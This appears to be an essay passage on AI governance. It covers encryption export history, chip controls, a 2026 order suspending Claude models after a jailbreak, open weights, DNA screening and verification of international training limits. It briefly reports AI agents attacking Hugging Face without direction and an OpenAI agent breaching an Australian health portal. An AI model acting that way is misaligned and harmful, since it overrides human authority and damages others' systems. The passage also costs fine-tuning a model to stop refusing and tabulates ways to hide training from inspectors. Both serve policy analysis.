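During the Cold War the US government put encryption on the same list as missiles and tanks, so exporting encryption software required a State Department licence. By the early 1990s officials readily approved only products with short keys, usually of 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to guess as a 40-bit one. Netscape offered Americans a version of its leading web browser with 128-bit keys, and everyone else a version with 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French researcher broke the 40-bit version's encryption in eight days, using about 120 computers.

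Strong encryption spread abroad despite US export controls. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared in other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed the program's code as a book, because the export rules did not cover books. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed edition of the code and turned it back into software.

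In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip. It would encrypt telephone calls strongly, but two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and combine the halves when the police had legal authority to listen. Manufacturers did not have to use the chip, and hardly anyone wanted it. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed that a user could forge the data the police needed to identify the key and still use the chip's encryption. The forgery took about 65,000 tries, which a computer could make in under an hour.

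The controls were also challenged under the constitutional right to free speech. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995. A federal judge held that computer code is speech, and in 1999 an appeals panel agreed that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The appeals court then withdrew the decision to rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before the rehearing, so the decision is not a settled precedent, though people often cite it as one.

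The US government relaxed its export controls on encryption in stages. In late 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's control and allowed firms to export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to add a way of recovering keys. It dropped that condition in 1998. From January 2000, firms could export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review.

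### Why control failed, and what is different about models

American export controls on encryption did little to keep it from anyone, because other countries had the mathematicians and ordinary computers needed to write good encryption software. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries. The controls cost American firms sales. They also weakened defenders, because online shops and banks needed strong encryption to protect their customers.

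The export controls on encryption did not fail completely. Most people abroad used whatever encryption came with their browser, which probably made American intelligence agencies' work easier for several years. But the weak versions remained after the controls ended. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted export-grade keys and that an attacker could trick some modern browsers into using them.

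Training a leading model differs from copying encryption software such as PGP because it takes thousands of scarce chips as well as knowledge. Copying a trained model is much more like copying PGP. The encryption precedent is therefore much more useful for judging attempts to recall published weights than for judging controls on training. It is also unsettled whether the First Amendment protects publishing weights. The judges in Bernstein's case reasoned that programmers read code to learn each other's ideas, but people don't read model weights for that purpose.

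### Chips for China

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25% of the revenue. In January 2026 officials stopped presuming that they would refuse such sales and began to judge applications case by case if they met security conditions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

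On 19 November, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used his powers under the export control law to release the licensing records, as the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that Chinese companies had asked for 3.4 million chips and that officials approved 879,000. About 31% of the approved chips were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which are all on a Pentagon list of companies it links to China's military. But Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that, of the four, only Tencent was already on the list when officials approved its purchase.

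Few of these chips seem to have reached China. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales there in the three months to October and has since stopped shipping them. Assuming a price of $30,000 per chip, that is 80,000 chips, or 9% of those approved. The records are therefore good evidence of how generously officials applied the policy, but they don't reliably show how much computing power China gained.

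Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced chips, partly to serve customers in China. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule that requires suppliers to get a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or about 20 other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, and most exports of advanced chips to Brazil and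 the four Asian countries now need one too.

The limit is low enough to matter for training. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 750 of them would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in

10²⁵ / (750 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 3.3 × 10⁷ seconds

or a little over a year, and the usual American threshold of 10²⁶ in more than ten. But fine-tuning a published 400-billion-weight model to stop refusing requests, which might take 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, would occupy the same chips for 80 seconds. A customer could also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centres. That would be awkward for training a single large model but perfectly adequate for running many copies of an existing one.

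A court may strike down the rule in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department used to say renting out computing power was not an export, and had asked Congress for a law to change this. Congress has not passed one.

The US Congress may soon pass other restrictions. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December three bills on chips were close to being added to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

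| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales to China of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell, a generation beyond the H200, and limit remote access to advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad |
| Match Act | Restrict sales of chip-making machines, after a period of negotiation with allies |

Lau and colleagues describe the first ban as permanent, while Eastland, whose report is slightly newer, says it would last at least 18 months. The chip industry had argued that tracking was untested and perhaps impossible. That objection became hard to maintain on 30 November, when Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking software.

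### The order that switched off Fable 5

Governments can also use export law to restrict access to a model directly. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for the public. The order covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the company disabled both models for everyone to comply. It presumably could not check the nationality of hundreds of millions of users that evening.

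*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the cause was a jailbreak found by Amazon, which the government considered a way to get Mythos-level abilities from Fable. Anthropic replied that the method amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws, and that it had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could find. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but the letter gave no details, so outsiders can't judge who was right.

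On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Customers elsewhere had by then gone more than two weeks without a tool that some of them presumably used to protect their systems. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to consider whether they need to check their AI users' nationality. OpenAI meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Sam Altman's complaint about "the government picking the customers".

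The order worked in a way the encryption controls never did, because Anthropic held the only authorised copies and could turn them off within hours. It was also very blunt, cutting off Americans as well as the foreigners it was aimed at.

The November rule on rented chips also repealed a Biden-era control on AI models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes the control, which required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The government never enforced it, and it never applied to open-weight models.

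### Publishing the weights

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, no order could have switched it off. If someone discovers a year after an open release that the model gives good advice on growing viruses, the developer can release a safer successor, but anyone who wants the advice will keep using the old model.

Whether this matters depends on the model's marginal risk. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed six questions for estimating it:

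- What is the threat, and who would carry it out?
- How large is the risk without open models?
- What defences already exist?
- How much risk does the open model add?
- How hard would it be to defend against the addition?
- What does the answer assume?

They found that earlier studies of misuse had usually skipped some of these questions, so the evidence was not enough to establish the marginal risk in most areas. The exception was sexual images of real people made without their consent, which open image models had already made easier to produce. The questions are still good, but the 2024 answers predate models that can take over a simulated company network.

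The value of restricting hosted models depends on how far open models lag behind them. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average gap at about three months, using a measure of general ability. The gap in AISI's cyber tests was longer in 2025 but had narrowed by July 2026. The two measures differ, but neither suggests that restricting hosted models alone would keep an ability scarce for years. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects today's most serious risks to come eventually from open models on consumer hardware, although he thinks many people will find the likely government responses almost as bad.

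Openness lets outside researchers study a model's inner workings without the developer's permission, and lets small firms build on it without paying a competitor. A hospital that runs its own copy can't lose access overnight, as Fable's users did. Openness also prevents a few companies, and the governments that can give them orders, from deciding who may use the technology. This last benefit is the most important, but it is also the hardest to separate from the danger, because it means that nobody can take the technology away from criminals.

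### The argument for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for the second strategy in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and in a follow-up from May 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

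1. The danger from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability.
2. Keeping the ability from attackers requires a bottleneck. AI has no lasting one, because the techniques are widely known, training keeps getting cheaper and rivals catch up within months.
3. A government that persists will need ever harsher rules, first on chips, then on open weights, and perhaps finally on where researchers may travel.
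4. Such a system is brittle. One leak or technical breakthrough defeats it, and society will have prepared less because it relied on the barrier.
5. Attacks still have to succeed somewhere, for example on a power grid's computers or in a laboratory. Defences there work whether the attacker used an open model, a stolen one or none.
6. Governments should therefore spend mainly on those defences.

The second step is the weakest. A temporary bottleneck can be useful even if there is no permanent one, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access may help in the short run. They call chip controls a modest measure and say that testing before release could give defenders more time, but they object to making restriction the main defence. The third step is a prediction about politics. The Fable order gives it some support, though the government lifted that order within three weeks.

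More importantly, they also concede that while most of the measures they recommend, such as early warning systems, whistleblower protection and research funding, would help however AI develops, some, including open releases, would make it harder to control an AI system much more capable than people. Somebody who thinks such a system is likely soon can accept the first group and reject the second. The attack on Hugging Face makes this choice more concrete, since it came from agents that no malicious user had directed.

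Resilience also requires action by many parties, including software firms, hospital managers, local governments and legislators. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American government is bad at coordinating this, and think this is one reason restrictions look attractive. Replacing a hospital's old computers, for example, takes money and several years, while an official can halt a model by sending a letter.

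### Software

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from software. For years, programs called fuzzers have found flaws by feeding software huge numbers of odd inputs, far faster than any person could. Fuzzers were free to anyone, including criminals, but defenders gained more from them because they could test their own products in depth and fix the flaws before release.

Foundation models may follow the same pattern, but fuzzers only found flaws, which people still had to turn into attacks. AI agents can now do much of that work too. The comparison therefore supports giving defenders access to the models, but is weaker evidence that releasing them openly would be harmless.

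The WannaCry attack of 2017 shows that both secrecy and software fixes can fail to prevent harm. The US National Security Agency had found a flaw in Windows and kept it secret. Microsoft released a free fix in March, hackers published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw in April, and in May criminals used the tool to lock computers around the world. Many of the people who needed the fix still did not have it, and the attack disrupted about a third of NHS trusts in England.

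Staged access, such as the early use of Mythos that Anthropic gave its partners under a programme called Project Glasswing, tries to give defenders a head start. The value of the head start depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose that a system has N flaws that a new model can find, and that its owner fixes a fraction r of the remaining ones each week. After t weeks the number left is

N × (1 − r)ᵗ

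In an invented example, a browser maker and a hospital each start with 1,000 software flaws. The browser maker fixes 10% of its remaining flaws each week, and the hospital fixes 2%. If attackers get a similar model after six months, the browser maker would have about 65 flaws left and the hospital about 590. After only three months, they would have about 250 and 770. The same delay can therefore nearly solve the problem for one defender and barely help another, though an attacker may need only one of the remaining flaws.

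Defence can therefore probably keep pace for widely used products with competent owners, but there is little evidence that it does for schools, hospitals and small public agencies. Narayanan and Kapoor want AI-assisted testing and rewards for reporting flaws to extend to these organisations. Early access for a hospital's software suppliers would also help, but someone would still have to install the fixes at the hospital.

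### Biology

Biological defences take longer to deploy than software defences. A software company can send out a fix within days, whereas the United States first authorised a COVID-19 vaccine eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was record speed. The best opportunity to prevent a biological attack is therefore to stop the attacker from obtaining the materials.

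DNA synthesis screening is the clearest example. Companies sell custom-made DNA by post. A company that screens compares each order with a database of dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. Many large firms do this voluntarily. But in 2024 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 providers had shipped disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus to them. Partial coverage gives limited protection, because an attacker can keep trying. If 90% of providers would catch an order and each attempt is independent, five attempts have a

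1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

chance of success, unless providers report suspicious orders to each other or to the police.

American rules have worked mainly through research grants. A 2024 framework required federally funded scientists to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The framework did not cover buyers using private money. A bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in early 2026 would fill this gap by requiring companies that sell DNA to screen orders. The European Commission proposed similar duties in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, while Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary.

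AI can weaken screening by redesigning a toxin so that its sequence looks unfamiliar while its shape stays much the same. Researchers led by Microsoft tested this and found that several screening programs missed many of the redesigned sequences. They worked with the programs' makers to correct this before publishing the results in 2025. The improved programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Screening recovered in this case, but it helped that friendly researchers found the problem first.

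Screening would be worthwhile even if AI added nothing to the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. But screening also restricts access, to DNA instead of to models, and it relies on a physical bottleneck of the kind they say AI lacks. Their proposals for biology therefore support a general preference for resilience less than their proposals for software do. The case for withholding a dangerous model is also stronger in biology, because a head start for defenders does little good if the defence takes a year to develop and the screening laws are unfinished.

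Developers can sometimes keep dangerous knowledge out of a model they publish. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of small models. The models' general abilities barely suffered, and attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens largely failed. The models could still use such information if someone supplied it in the prompt, so the method would protect less against an attacker who already had the right papers. It is also poorly suited to preventing hacking, because attackers need mostly the same knowledge that programmers need to write secure code.

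## International agreements and verification

A country can screen DNA orders, strengthen its hospitals' networks and license its own developers, and still suffer harm from a model trained or tested abroad. In 2026 Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia can punish such an intrusion under its own law, but it can't easily make an American laboratory isolate its agents. Governments also hesitate to slow their own developers if they expect a rival state to use the delay to get ahead.

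A treaty is less necessary than it may seem, however. Most of the leading developers are in the United States or China, so two national laws would cover them. Other countries can ban products that break their rules. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) wants every country to do this immediately instead of waiting for coordination. But a market ban has no direct effect on a model that a foreign laboratory uses only internally, or on weights that anyone can download.

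An agreement could have any of six functions:

| Function | What governments would do | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared science | Appoint experts to assess the evidence | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| Standards | Agree on how to test and secure the technology | The IAEA's safety standards for reactors |
| Incident alerts | Warn each other quickly | The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents |
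| Inspection | Let outsiders check what each country declares | IAEA safeguards |
| Limits | Forbid or cap an activity | The Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Joint development | Do the dangerous work only in a shared institution | The Acheson-Lilienthal plan, which governments never adopted |

The functions lower in the table generally require governments to give up more control. In nuclear history, the most demanding proposal came first.

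### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson of the State Department published a plan drafted by a panel under David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company. The panel doubted that inspectors could police national nuclear industries, because the same plants can make fuel for power stations and material for bombs. It therefore proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. Any country found running such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for.

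President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, wanted to ban the weapons first and set up controls later. In December a UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not go ahead without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

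Hatz cites one study that attributes the Baruch Plan's failure to Cold War tensions, fears about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics, and another that stresses the Soviet view that the plan was an attempt to preserve American dominance. Stalin was already building a bomb, so he might have rejected any version. But Baruch's terms made the plan easy to refuse, because the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors while the United States still had its weapons.

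The IAEA, founded in 1957, had the more modest task of promoting peaceful nuclear technology and checking that countries did not divert it to weapons. At first it inspected only particular plants and materials, often because the country that supplied them required inspections.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 extended the checks through a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, they got access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Nearly every country has joined. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and all three have nuclear weapons. According to a study that Hatz cites, the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the weapons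 from spreading further.

### How inspectors account for plutonium

A country under safeguards declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it, much as a bank does with cash. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they find. They count fuel rods, weigh containers, take samples, and leave behind seals and cameras that reveal whether anyone has moved material between visits. For each plant they calculate

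unexplained loss = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The IAEA compares losses of nuclear material with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. The agency aims to detect within a month the loss of 8 kg of plutonium that is ready for use in a weapon.

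Measurement error limits what this method can detect. If a plant that reprocesses used fuel handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the error could be as large as 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors at such plants therefore also rely on cameras and continuous monitoring.

A more serious weakness was that the inspectors' job was only to verify what a country declared. This became clear in Iraq, which had joined the treaty. Inspectors regularly checked its declared material and found it in order. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had also been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in undeclared buildings at the same research centre they had been visiting.

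In 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol to address this. Countries that accept it must also report on their uranium mines, nuclear research and production of key equipment. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice and take dust samples, which can reveal particles of enriched uranium. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary, and some of the countries that cause the most concern have refused it or stopped applying it.

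Enforcing an agreement also requires stopping violations once they are detected. In 1992 inspectors' samples showed that North Korea had made more plutonium than it admitted. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

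The Soviet Union helped to found the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its own weapons programme, partly under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments were suspicious but only learned how large the programme was after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

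Governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, American drug companies lobbied against this because they feared losing trade secrets. The United States rejected the draft inspection agreement in 2001.

Biology is also harder to inspect than nuclear technology. A tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can grow them for a weapon, and because a tiny sample can multiply, there is no threshold amount comparable to 8 kg of plutonium. Training a foundation model is like nuclear technology in that it requires a lot of equipment that inspectors can count. Once trained, the model is more like a biological sample, because anyone with a copy of the weights can make more.

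### Counting chips

Suppose that countries agree not to train any model with 10²⁶ FLOP or more without permission. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the number needed to finish such a run in 100 days is

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 100 × 86,400) ≈ 29,000 chips

The chips would use about 40 megawatts, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling, which is roughly as much as 30,000 American homes use. A building with that much power needs large cables, transformers and cooling equipment, so a foreign intelligence agency would have a reasonable chance of finding it. Inspectors would also need to visit often, because one visit a year on a random day has only a 27% chance of falling within the 100-day run. Monthly visits would include at least three during the run.

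A government determined to cheat would not have to do it this way:

| How it trains the model | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| At one site, in 100 days | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| At one site, in 1,000 days | 2,900 | 4 MW |
| At 100 linked sites, in 100 days, at half the efficiency | 580 per site | 0.8 MW per site |
| At one site, in 100 days, with algorithms that need an eighth of the computation | 3,600 | 5 MW |
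| Inside a declared 960 MW campus, in 100 days | 29,000 of about 690,000 | 4% of the site's power |

The second and third methods have drawbacks. A model that takes almost three years to train may be out of date when it is finished, and distant sites need fast connections that might attract attention. The fourth method's only drawback for the cheat is the time it takes. The run would use only 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the legal limit.

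Another problem is that a government could use 116,000 chips that are each a quarter as fast. That many should be easier to find, unless inspectors ignore them because the agreement covers only the most advanced chips.

The last method resembles diverting material from a plutonium plant. If inspectors could account for the campus's computation only to within 5%, the margin of error would be larger than the computation used in the forbidden training run.

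### What verification research has found

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks, much as the IAEA had to after Iraq. Inspectors have to confirm that declared uses of chips are what the operator claims, and rule out undeclared uses in both known and hidden data centres. The working paper, which had not yet been peer reviewed, concentrates on activity that uses thousands of chips for months.

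It proposes six ways of checking. Three rely on equipment: security features built into chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on information from people, gathered through whistleblowers, staff interviews, and intelligence agencies.

If each method had an independent 30% chance of revealing a violation, the chance that at least one would succeed is

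1 − 0.7⁶ = 88%

The methods that rely on people could start fairly soon, and Pasechnik's defection shows how much one insider can reveal. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get round the equipment until researchers make substantial progress. With only the three methods that rely on people, the chance of detection would be 66%. These percentages are invented, and the methods would not be fully independent in practice, since a state that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews.

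*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a way to detect training hidden inside a data centre whose operator claims only to be running finished models. In ordinary large-scale training, the chips calculate together, exchange results and start again, so their power use follows a rhythm. The paper's detector looks for that rhythm in power meter readings. It caught most of the hidden runs within a day and withstood many attempts at concealment. This would be a big improvement on checking total power use, because even a run that takes 4% of a site's power has a rhythm. But the method depends on the chips working in step, and anyone hiding a run has a strong incentive to develop a way of training that avoids this.

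Another approach is to record a data centre's traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that turns all data entering or leaving the site into short codes. The codes do not reveal the data, but they would change if the data changed. Inspectors could later choose a period and ask the operator to show that its declared work produces the same codes. The paper offers only a design and deliberately does not address undeclared sites.

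According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. It also does worse when operators spread the training across several providers. Infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat, but inspectors can't tell from power use alone whether a data centre is training AI or running a climate simulation.

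*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals for verification and finds that they overlap heavily. Six include satellites and five include whistleblower protections as ways to find hidden sites. The paper also considers whether these measures would still work as the computing power needed to break an agreement falls and more people can obtain it. Better algorithms could cut the number of chips needed from 29,000 to 3,600.

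Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are hopeful about verification because physical inspection can often replace technology that does not exist yet. An inspector who can examine the equipment in a data centre needs fewer advanced sensors, but also sees more of what the operator wants to keep secret.

### Diplomacy in 2026

Governments have so far agreed mainly on the first functions in the table, shared science and incident alerts. The United States and China took the most important step. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their Beijing summit in May to start an official dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. At their Washington summit in September, they added a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House described the talks as an exchange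 of views on risks and benefits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

Neither leader promised to limit anything. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump ruled out slowing American development and did not want to share technology with China because the United States was ahead. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that in November his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip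 row* says that China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough.

An incident channel is useful only if officials know about incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. Congress has not passed a federal reporting law, so the federal government might first learn of a serious incident from the press. The response to Chernobyl is an encouraging precedent because governments agreed quickly despite the Cold War. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and they adopted a convention on early notification that September, which took effect in October.

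The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI with 40 experts, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026). UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026) reports that in June the panel warned that malicious users of AI, or AI acting on its own, could cause catastrophic harm. Governments discussed AI at a first UN dialogue in Geneva in July, and the panel published a brief on loss of human control in September.

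The same day, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed a joint statement, published on the Finnish president's website as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked companies for mandatory testing before release and asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models reach certain capabilities. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared this institution to the IAEA. But Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding, specifies no thresholds, and was not signed by the United States, China, Britain or France. An inspection agency that covered only the signatories would miss nearly all the leading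 developers.

On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told a summit in Barbados that governments should agree on a framework for AI risks by next year, with independent oversight (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). He seems to have had standards in mind more than limits. He spoke of comparable tests, common terms and lessons from incidents, and did not want one set of rules for every country (WAM, *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*, 2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the deadline (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*).

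Canada has proposed a smaller institution, the Technology Stability Board, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations but can't compel countries to follow them. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September that the new board would evaluate models before their release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. That would go well beyond the role of the Financial Stability Board, which does not examine individual banks. On 3 December Solomon called the new board urgent but would not confirm that it would be created, as Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports.

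Researchers have proposed much stricter arrangements. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an agency that would develop standards, inspect the largest data centres and help countries share the benefits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a stricter treaty, led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require countries to monitor any group of more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent. An unmonitored group of 16 chips would need about five years to reach the limit, so the treaty would largely prevent cheating with scattered sites. But it would ban training even the 70-billion-weight model in the earlier example, which took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors would have to keep track of equipment that fits into a single room.

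### Sovereignty, secrecy, unequal terms and speed

The day after the leaders' statement, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026). Supporters of an agreement can reply that countries accept inspectors when they gain something in return, such as knowledge of what their rivals are doing. That argument is persuasive for a country that fears foreign models more than it dislikes foreign inspectors, but it will not persuade a president who believes his country is safely ahead. Limits on the best models would have little effect without the United States.

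A more practical objection is that someone inspecting a training run might steal the weights or learn how the developer achieved its results. Soviet objections to inspectors held up arms control for years, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. When the superpowers did agree on limits in the early 1970s, each monitored the other with satellites and other intelligence. The paper proposes limiting AI inspections to the largest clusters and designing them to protect trade secrets. The 1993 chemical weapons treaty is a hopeful precedent, because American chemical companies supported it even though it lets inspectors into their plants. But unlike a chemical company, an AI developer could lose its whole investment if an inspector copied the weights, so AI inspectors probably need methods like the traffic codes, which let them check data without reading it.

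The terms of an agreement could also be unfair. A cap on training that took effect today would preserve the lead of whoever has the best model, much as the Baruch Plan seemed to do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave five countries a privilege it denied to everyone else, and India stayed out partly for that reason. According to VOA, former White House official Chris McGuire said that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That gives China little reason to accept such a cap. Hatz describes a proposal called "Chips for Peace" that tries to make the terms fairer. Its members would regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI, and together withhold essential supplies from countries that stayed out. Sharing benefits such as better hospitals might not be enough for a country that wants military equality.

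Negotiation may also be too slow. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took about three years of serious negotiation and almost two more to enter into force. If an AI treaty took five years and the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that took 29,000 chips to train when talks began would take about 900 when the treaty took effect. Negotiators could let a technical body lower the threshold, but governments would then be accepting limits they had not seen.

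A crisis can speed up negotiations. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated a nuclear test treaty in less than two weeks in July 1963. They had argued about inspections for years and reached agreement by banning only the tests that each side could detect from outside, in the air, in space and under water. Underground tests continued, in greater numbers than before. Baker and colleagues want governments to fund and test verification tools now so that the tools are ready if a similar opportunity arises. A hurried AI agreement would probably cover only very large training runs, because countries can already hope to detect those, and would leave out distillation, fine-tuning and the copying of weights.
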